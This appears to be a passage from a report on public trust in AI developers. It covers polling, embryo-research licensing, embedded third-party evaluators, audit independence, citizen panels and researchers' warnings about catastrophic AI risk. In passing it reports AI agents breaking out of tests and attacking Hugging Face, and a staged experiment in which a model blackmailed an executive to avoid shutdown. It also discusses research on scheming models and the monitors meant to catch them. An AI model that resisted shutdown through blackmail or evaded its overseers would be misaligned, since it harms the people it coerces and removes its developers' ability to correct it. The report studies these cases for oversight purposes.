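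Even if the three-point rise in September was real, it would not show whether the pauses helped. OpenAI and Anthropic halted work because of accidents, so people heard about the accidents and the pauses within a few weeks, often in the same article. If the accidents raised the negative share by six points and the pauses lowered it by three, the net rise would be three points. The same rise could occur if the accidents had no effect and the pauses frightened people. Two waves of a poll measure only the net change between them, so they can't separate the two effects.

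There were other influences between the August and September waves: an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, a colleague estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent, and Amodei published his first essay. The September wave ended on 20 September, before anyone in Australia or elsewhere had heard about the Medicare portal.

The companies' calls for a slowdown reached most people. In the September poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about them. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. But 73 per cent also worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, so many people evidently favoured a slowdown while remaining dissatisfied with the companies' conduct. Reuters' published account doesn't compare people who had followed the news with people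 who had not. Such a comparison would only be suggestive anyway, because worried people follow news about AI more closely.

Question wording greatly affects these totals. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll the month before, only 11 per cent called AI positive and about half were unsure or did not answer. The gap probably reflects how easily each poll let people avoid taking a side, rather than a change in opinion.

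None of these questions is about the researchers who build the models, and only the one about preventing harm is directly about what the companies have done. To isolate the effect of a pause, pollsters would need one that did not follow an accident. Anthropic's November delay comes closest, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for limits on AI a few hours after Amodei's essay, and Anthropic's shares had been in the news for days.

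In August, before the public knew about the Medicare breach, the polling company JWS Research found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity and 28 per cent were torn. Asking the same question now would show how far opinion of AI has moved since, but not whether Kwon's apology did any good, because Australians heard it less than two weeks after they heard about the breach.

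## Outside checks and public participation

After the accidents of 2026, the public mostly had to take the companies' word for what they had stopped and what they had repaired. If independent inspectors check the work, people can take less on faith. The public can also help decide the terms on which the work goes ahead, which matters to people who believe the scientists but object that nobody consulted them.

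### How Britain came to license embryo research

British embryologists faced both kinds of doubt in the early 1980s. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) had been born in 1978, and scientists could now keep human embryos alive in a dish and experiment on them. In 1982 the government appointed a 16-person committee, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend what the law should allow. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* (Chadwick and Wilson, 2018) explains that politicians had stopped believing that medical researchers alone should settle the ethics of their own work. Philosophers and lawyers offered to act as go-betweens who could assure the public that "no nameless horrors were going on in laboratories".

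The Warnock Committee heard from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the committee never published this evidence or made clear how it had used it. In 1984 it recommended that scientists be allowed to study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation under licence from a new public body, and that research beyond 14 days be a crime. Three members rejected all embryo research, and four more objected to creating embryos for it.

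The committee could not settle the question of an embryo's moral worth. According to *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, the committee cared more about having trustworthy limits in place than about exactly what they were. The 14-day limit it chose is also easy for an inspector to check because it depends on the embryo's age.

The report did not calm people at once. A minister told Parliament in December 1985 that 105 organisations broadly supported the recommendations on embryo research and 75 opposed them, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of debates. He had also received more than 4,000 letters from individuals, nearly all expressing concern about the research. Earlier that year MPs had voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban the research, but it ran out of time.

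Hansard records that MPs debated embryo research again in April 1990. They voted 364 to 193 against an amendment that would have let the new authority license fertility treatment but not research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began licensing and inspecting laboratories the next year. The law bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing it.

It is unclear how much of this reversal the promise of inspection brought about. *The embryo as moral work object* calls the HFEA crucial to the passage of the Act, because it would make scientists answerable to the public. But MPs also had a new reason to want the research. Five days before the vote, Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancy after preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), a test of embryos that let parents avoid passing on a serious disease. Winston thought this had "decisively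 altered" opinion in Parliament. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) adds that the politics had helped to produce the breakthrough. Powell hated embryo research but approved of PGD, so the scientists' lobby promised it, and he demanded to see the projects.

The two explanations are compatible, since an MP could have voted for the research because of its benefits but opposed it if there had been no licensing body. MPs could also look at five years of conduct under a voluntary licensing scheme with lay members, which the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had run since 1985. This evidence is about Parliament, though, and votes and letters to MPs are poor measures of how far the public trusted embryologists.

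Critics have since questioned how strict the inspectors are. An article in *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose*, from the Progress Educational Trust, complains that the HFEA had never ultimately refused a research licence. The government explained that the HFEA works closely with research teams as they develop their projects, which the critic took as a sign that it was too close to them. A record without refusals could mean that the authority approves everything, or that scientists drop or repair weak proposals before a final decision. Outsiders would need to know how often the authority made scientists change their plans to tell which is true. The article also says that the HFEA kept out people who wanted stronger protection for embryos, although Warnock had asked for a wide-ranging membership so that the public would believe in the authority's independence.

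### What an AI evaluator can see

Third-party evaluators of AI do a similar job but have no fixed limit to enforce. An evaluator with the least access sends a model questions or tasks and reads the answers, much as a customer would. One with more access can test a version without the usual safeguards, read records of what the company's agents have done, or study the model's internal workings. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

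A good test result is weak evidence of how an AI model will behave in conditions nobody tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings evaluators test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results get less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

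Evaluators may also not get everything they ask for. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but needed six days over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to have fewer such problems because they work inside the company for months and can talk to its staff. In September, Amodei and Altman had both promised to admit them, with what Altman called "employee-like access."

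Anthropic went some way towards this in October by giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system in which METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without the company's approval, while those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

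OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have published.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six staff | Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Anthropic can remove narrow categories, such as customer data |
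| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs permission to publish |
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower task than METR had proposed |
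| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo with a concern, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An investigator would especially want to hear from such an employee alone. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI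 follows its own safety rules.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has inside knowledge but also a grievance, because OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, apparently over information they shared with outsiders. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce plans a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will partly test whether OpenAI does so.

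### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter from evaluators that sets minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. One condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates.

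Accountants learned why such a rule is needed from the case of Arthur Andersen. In 2000, the firm earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Andersen soon followed.

Experimental evidence also suggests that it matters who pays an auditor. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) sent other inspectors to repeat the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the inspectors found that 59 per cent did. A clean report was therefore almost useless. Even if every plant that the auditors failed had really broken the limit, only 41 of every 93 plants that passed were within it. That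 is 44 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of all plants.

The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a common fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show the effect of the common fund alone. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the intentions of an AI model. But an AI company that chooses and pays its own evaluator is using an arrangement very similar to the one that failed in Gujarat.

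METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment for assessing risks, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It still depends on companies inviting it back. METR and Redwood told readers that the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings, and this disclosure makes the report more credible, but it also shows that an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure to be tactful.

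Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. But those inspectors work for the state, and a bank cannot remove them if it dislikes their findings.

### What evaluators may publish

Amodei said in September that embedded evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and ten days later it gave METR the right to publish without approval.

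The companies have secrets worth protecting, but sometimes a trade secret is also evidence of danger. For instance, how a company trained a model may explain why the model deceives people. Apollo's terms with OpenAI handle this fairly well. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can then tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. METR has a similar right at Anthropic. Readers can judge a report much better if they know that the evaluator thinks a removal was unjustified.

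### The White House accord and audit laws

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies reached a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after his preferred name for AI. Each company is to monitor its models, have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and have an independent committee of its board oversee everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes.

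The White House later gave dates for carrying out the accord. After a meeting on 3 December, it said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and would aim to have the board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor in time, but they will find it harder to judge the quality of the audit because each company can choose its own auditor and test.

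Unlike the accord, a statute such as Illinois's audit law imposes a legal duty, which a company cannot escape by changing its own policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The European Union combines law with voluntary commitments. Companies that sign the code of practice for its AI Act agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

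### Can an audit replace trust with paperwork?

O'Neill doubts that more auditing will produce more trust. In *Called to Account*, one of her 2002 Reith Lectures, she argued that Britain had tried to make teachers, doctors and police officers accountable by giving them targets and detailed reporting duties. Officials chose the measures largely because they were easy to count, and professionals learned to focus on the measures instead of their pupils and patients. Members of the public who suspected this had a new reason for distrust.

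The same could easily happen at AI companies. A board committee might receive a quarterly report that all 40 controls are in place, while the engineers know that an agent has found a way around one. In July 2026, OpenAI would have passed a check that required only having a monitoring system, even though the company had not applied its system to the tests in which its agents broke out.

But O'Neill objected to bad auditing, and she proposed a better kind, called intelligent accountability. People with enough time and experience would make independent judgements and report them in words that others can assess. The METR and Redwood investigation was fairly close to this, since the researchers read transcripts, noticed what was missing and explained what the agents seemed to be trying to do. Few members of the public could make the inquiries O'Neill recommends at an AI laboratory, so someone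 has to make them on the public's behalf. That evaluator is easier to trust when she has no stake in the answer and other evaluators can check her work.

### Does outside testing raise trust in AI developers?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether outside checks affect public trust in AI scientists. The closest studies concern trust in AI products. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Americans and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, in both low-stakes and high-stakes uses. Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found that seals of approval generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

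If the second result carries over to developers, even a good evaluation will do little for a company's reputation if nobody has heard of the evaluator. Few Americans are likely to know what METR is, so the effect may be slow and come mostly through journalists and scientists who do. A study could test this directly by giving people the same account of a new model and varying only whether the safety claim came from the company, an evaluator it had paid, or an evaluator it could not choose. It would then ask how much they trusted the company's researchers.

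Older work on nuclear power suggests that people care whether outsiders have any authority. In 1993, Slovic asked 103 students how much various events would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear plant near their home. Most of the good news barely raised their trust. The exception was an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. The finding is only suggestive, since the participants were students imagining a plant. No evaluator of AI models or panel of citizens has that kind of authority over AI.

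### The Cambridge review board

Cambridge, Massachusetts, nearly gave ordinary residents such authority in 1976. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the second-highest level of containment, and needed the city's permission. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarreled with the university, called public hearings that June.

Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) describes a televised shouting match that ran past midnight. Vellucci demanded a guarantee of zero risk, which no scientist could give. One councillor, Saundra Graham, wondered why the scientists had left the matter to people who were not scientists. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who opposed the laboratory, told her that choosing a pipette was a scientific question but whether to go ahead with the research was not. The public paid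 for the work and bore its risks, he said, so "let them decide". Another councillor, David Clem, realised he could not judge the biology, so he looked at who had written the safety rules. He did not think people with a stake in an activity should regulate it.

In July the council voted five to four for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments and created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), by a group of radical scientists who wanted a much wider ban, complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides of the hearings. It also reported that the board had nine members, several of whom worked in public health and none of whom were research scientists. The members included a structural engineer, a physician, a nun who worked at a hospital, and Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy. Daniel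 Hayes, who ran a heating-oil business, chaired the board.

The board met about twice a week through the autumn, and the city extended the halt to give the board time to finish. Members heard dozens of hours of testimony from scientists on both sides. They also staged a mock trial in which advocates for and against the research cross-examined each other, with the board as jury. This let people without scientific training use the experts' disagreement, because each side had a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case.

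In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead. It accepted the national guidelines and added conditions, including health monitoring for laboratory workers, tests of the bacteria, and a permanent city committee on biological hazards. The council made these recommendations law in February. Unlike the national guidelines, the city's rules applied to everyone who did such work in Cambridge.

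Nobody surveyed residents before and after, so there is no measure of whether they came to trust the biologists. Vellucci evidently still distrusted them in May 1977, when he asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether sightings of a "strange, orange-eyed creature" in New England had anything to do with recombinant DNA. But the dispute died down, and the researchers got their laboratory under rules that a group of their neighbours had agreed to.

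Cambridge now has more than 250 biotechnology companies. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, which presents the work of the historian Luis Campos, credits the board's policies with helping to make the city a world capital of the industry. Companies like to know the rules before they build, and Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, moved in soon after the city extended its rules to commercial work in 1981. But Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the industry anyway, and the San Francisco area became just as important a centre without a Cambridge-style board. Still, letting residents set conditions did not drive the science away.

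### GM Nation?

Britain tried public participation on a much larger scale in the summer of 2003, after the public had turned against genetically modified (GM) food. The government paid for GM Nation?, a national debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially, and an independent board ran it. Organisers counted more than 600 local meetings between early June and 18 July, and people returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of those who replied did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

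Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, so the debate attracted people who already felt strongly. Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 1,363 people that summer and found that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. Most Britons were sceptical or undecided, but far less hostile than the questionnaires suggested. The organisers had foreseen this self-selection and recruited 77 people without strong involvement in the issue for smaller discussions. They also grew more doubtful as they learned more, which counts against the deficit model, but 77 people is a small sample for a claim about the country.

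The debate's timing was a bigger problem than its sampling, because people spent six weeks discussing GM crops without the evidence that the government itself considered most relevant. The government had commissioned a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits to inform the decision. It published the study a week before the debate ended and the review three days after it ended. Results from the large farm trials, which tested how GM crops affected wildlife, came out in October.

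In March 2004 ministers rejected GM beet and oilseed rape and approved one type of GM maize with conditions, which led its developer, Bayer, to drop it. The ministers' decisions closely followed the results of the farm trials, so nobody could tell what effect the public debate had. In Cambridge, nine people had studied one proposal for months and the council had enacted their answer, whereas participants in GM Nation? could only give their views on a decision that the government would make.

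### Public input into AI

AI companies have mostly asked the public how their models should behave, which is a smaller question than whether to build them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, a list of principles that the company uses in training. A survey firm chose participants to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. They used an online tool called Polis to submit 1,127 short statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's statements.

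About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one experimental model on each constitution. The models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test.

Anthropic had not promised to use the result. It later added one principle from the exercise, on disability, to the constitution of Claude 3, which it released. Its own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, after asking outside experts for comments. The exercise seems to have been sincere as research, but participants who thought they were helping to govern Claude would have been mostly mistaken.

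OpenAI did something similar in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge how a model should answer contentious requests, and compared their judgements with its written rules. It changed some rules as a result and explained why it did not adopt other suggestions. Giving reasons is an improvement, because people can see that somebody considered their view and can argue with the answer. But OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which suggestions to adopt.

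Governments have consulted the public on wider questions. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to advise on the European Union's AI policy. Random selection avoids the main fault of GM Nation? because campaigners can't volunteer to take part, though people can still decline the invitation. The panel's advice was not binding either.

Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) tested whether that matters for trust by giving 3,102 Belgians different accounts of how a government had reached a decision. People supported the political process more when the government had consulted a citizens' panel and adopted all its recommendations than when elected politicians had decided without a panel. They supported it less when the government had consulted a panel and ignored its recommendations than when there had been no panel.

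The participants were judging a government, and they might expect less from a company. But if they react the same way to a company, an AI company that invites the public to deliberate risks its reputation unless it knows beforehand what it is willing to concede. It could limit that risk by asking about fewer things and committing to act on the answers. For example, it might publish a promise to let a randomly chosen panel decide what its accident reports must contain, before the panel meets.

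## Warning the public about catastrophic risk

A citizens' panel can't weigh a danger until someone describes it, and few people can describe the dangers of advanced AI as well as the researchers who build it. In 2009 leading AI researchers thought the public worried too much about losing control of intelligent machines, but by 2026 some researchers were resigning from AI companies to say that the public should worry more. People who hear such a warning have to judge both the danger and the person describing it, and they usually can't check either.

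### From reassurance to alarm

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel on AI's long-term future, and AAAI asked it to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, nearly all computer scientists.

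The AAAI panel met at Asilomar in February 2009, partly because of the site's association with the biologists of 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the members doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Some members suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. This was close to the deficit model, since it treated public alarm as a gap in knowledge. But the panel did not dismiss the subject, since it also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do.

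Paul Berg gave AI researchers his usual advice to engage the public before opposition hardens, according to Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*.

The researchers' comfort did not last long. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the early warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed over-hyped. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Scientists should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a person who relied on their reassurance in 2009 would have learned that it could be out of date within five years.

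More than 70 researchers signed an open letter in January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The letter, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), says that AI might help end disease and poverty, and asks for research to make sure AI systems "do what we want them to do". It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. At least eight members of the AAAI panel signed, including Horvitz and Selman. Other signatories included Yann LeCun, who later ridiculed fears of extinction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

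In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the next statement, the much blunter *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence said that the world should make preventing human extinction from AI a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Horvitz signed this one too. The statement did not call for any particular law or for anyone to stop work.

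On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that such AI will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition gives the public a say, which the one-sentence statement of 2023 did not. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, among them Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Future of Life Institute said that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

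In 2026, individual employees went further than their companies. Nearly 1,400 signed the July letter on pacing AI development, according to Scripps News' *Gambling with our lives*. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI was improving faster than researchers' ability to reliably monitor and control it. Two days later, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The National's *AI could kill us all* (2026) called his message the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry.

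### What many signatures prove

A joint statement can persuade people because several hundred scientists are unlikely to all be cranks. It can also persuade other scientists to speak, since a researcher who worries in private may say nothing for years if she thinks she is alone. The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement to create "common knowledge", meaning that researchers who took the danger seriously would know that others did, and that the others knew it too.

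But long lists of names are weaker evidence than they look, because signatories tend to read the same papers and talk to one another. Suppose each expert's estimate of a danger is partly wrong, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The average of *n* such estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* were 0.3, a hundred experts would be worth about 3.3 independent experts, and ten thousand would be worth hardly any more. The Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015 signatures on the superintelligence statement. Most of those signatures show support for the demand and add little to the evidence that the danger is real.

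Another weakness is that people can sign the same text for different reasons, as LeCun and Yudkowsky did in 2015. A reader who took the 2015 letter as proof of a consensus about danger would have felt misled once the two started to argue in public. The 2023 text was harder to misread, but a signatory could have thought extinction was likely or just possible enough to deserve attention.

The organisers of the 2025 statement also recruited people with no expertise in AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Prince Harry's signature adds no evidence about superintelligence, and some readers will take the cause less seriously because of it. Including both Bannon and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama, may still be useful, because Americans' views of AI scientists were not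 very partisan in 2025 and the scientists have good reason to keep them that way.

### The comparison with nuclear war

Most people don't know how a computer program could kill everyone, but they know that a nuclear war or a pandemic can kill millions. The 2023 statement listed AI alongside these two risks, which conveyed the size of the danger without explaining how it might come about. The comparison also suggests a remedy, because governments have negotiated treaties on nuclear weapons and set up agencies to track diseases.

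The comparison can backfire. People know about Hiroshima and lived through COVID-19, but no AI system has caused a disaster on that scale. A careful reader may feel that the signatories used proven dangers to make an unproven one seem more credible. The signatories claimed only that the risks deserve similar priority, not that they are equally likely, but newspaper headlines seldom keep that distinction.

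The comparison also puts company leaders in an awkward position. No government lets a private firm build nuclear weapons on the promise that it will be careful. If Sam Altman and Dario Amodei believe AI belongs in the same category, people can fairly ask why their companies sell it.

### Warning people about your own work

People tend to believe a speaker who argues against his own interest. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read either a criminal's or a prosecutor's views on how much power courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

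By this reasoning, an AI researcher who says AI is dangerous should be more credible than a campaigner who says the same. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of the technology he had helped invent. He had little to gain from these warnings, which reflected badly on his life's work.

A company leader's interest is less clear than that of the criminal in the experiment, because a warning that frightens customers might also impress investors.

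A company leader who warns of a danger while adding to it may also lose credibility. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) asked Americans about climate researchers who advised people to use less energy. Respondents found the researchers much less credible if they used a lot of energy themselves. In a later study by the same team, the researchers recovered most of the lost credibility if they had since cut their energy use.

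AI companies can answer that stopping alone would only help careless rivals, whereas a climate scientist who gives up flying at least reduces emissions a little. Even if this argument is right, the public needs a good deal of trust to accept it, because a careless company would say the same thing. The studies of climate researchers suggest that the public listens more to people who have visibly given something up.

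### Resigning to warn

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and NDTV reported that he left before his Anthropic shares had vested. Careless or insincere employees seldom resign from well-paid jobs, so his resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said.

A sincere person can be mistaken, though. Coxon learned a lot from his work about how quickly models improve, but less about whether a very capable model would act against people. Scripps News called him "relatively junior". In Mayer and colleagues' terms, resigning is evidence of integrity and perhaps of benevolence, but not of ability.

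His most useful testimony was about his colleagues. According to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Outsiders could not have learned this from a technical report, and other insiders could confirm or deny it. Two confirmed at least part of it. Samuel Marks, who works on the oversight of AI systems at Anthropic, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.)

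If Coxon's account is right, it raises trust in him but lowers trust in the people he described. A person who learns that scientists sound calm in public and frightened in private has reason to doubt every calm statement they have made. British officials lost trust over BSE in a similar way, by leaving out doubts to avoid alarming people.

Coxon was careful to tell CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, because they are not intelligent enough to outwit people on that scale. He worried about later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and he suggested responses, including a temporary ban on making models more capable. His first readers may have missed these points, since tens of millions of people saw the thread on X and probably far fewer saw the interview. Scripps News also misreported Hubinger's estimate of the risk as below 10 per cent, when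 he had written that it was above 10 per cent.

Resignation also has practical drawbacks. If the most worried researchers leave, a company loses the employees who were most likely to object from inside, and the public may have less reason to trust those who remain. A researcher can also resign only once, and soon afterward no longer knows what goes on in the laboratory.

### Showing people what models do

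A demonstration requires less trust than a warning, because other researchers can repeat it. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 models from several companies handled email for a fictional firm. The emails revealed to each model that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs.

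Such a result is vivid, and Anthropic published it even though it made the company's own product look bad. Anthropic explained that it had arranged the scenario to leave the model few other options, and that it had not seen this behaviour in real use. Many people heard only that an AI had blackmailed someone. If they later learn that the firm, the executive and the affair were made up, they may feel that the researchers tricked them, even though the researchers disclosed this from the beginning.

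Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, made a more technical criticism in 2025. They compared research on scheming AI models with 1970s studies that seemed to show apes using language. The ape researchers had relied too much on striking anecdotes and had been too ready to see human intentions in animals. Summerfield and colleagues thought some AI researchers were making the same mistakes, often in studies that lacked a control condition. Correcting these problems, as they advised, would make demonstrations of scheming less dramatic but harder to dismiss.

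The break-in at Hugging Face was more convincing than any staged test because nobody had planned it and the victim reported it first. Coxon called such events "warning shots". But scientists can't choose when one happens, and an accident that supports their warnings also leads people to ask why they let it happen.

### Are the warnings advertisements or distractions?

The charge that companies warn of danger to advertise their products fits the 2023 statement, which several chief executives signed, better than it fits Coxon's thread. Coxon denied that the thread was "a marketing stunt" and said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, which an advertiser would be unlikely to tell customers. The charge also fits Hinton and Bengio poorly, since they don't sell models. Still, a warning can help a company's sales even if the person who gives it doesn't intend that.

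Another common criticism is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and defends paying attention to the larger risk. Its title refers to the idea that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) sides with the critics and challenges each step in the argument that AI will become superintelligent and then lethal. It predates the 2026 break-ins, which showed that agents can act against their developers' wishes but not that they could threaten humanity.

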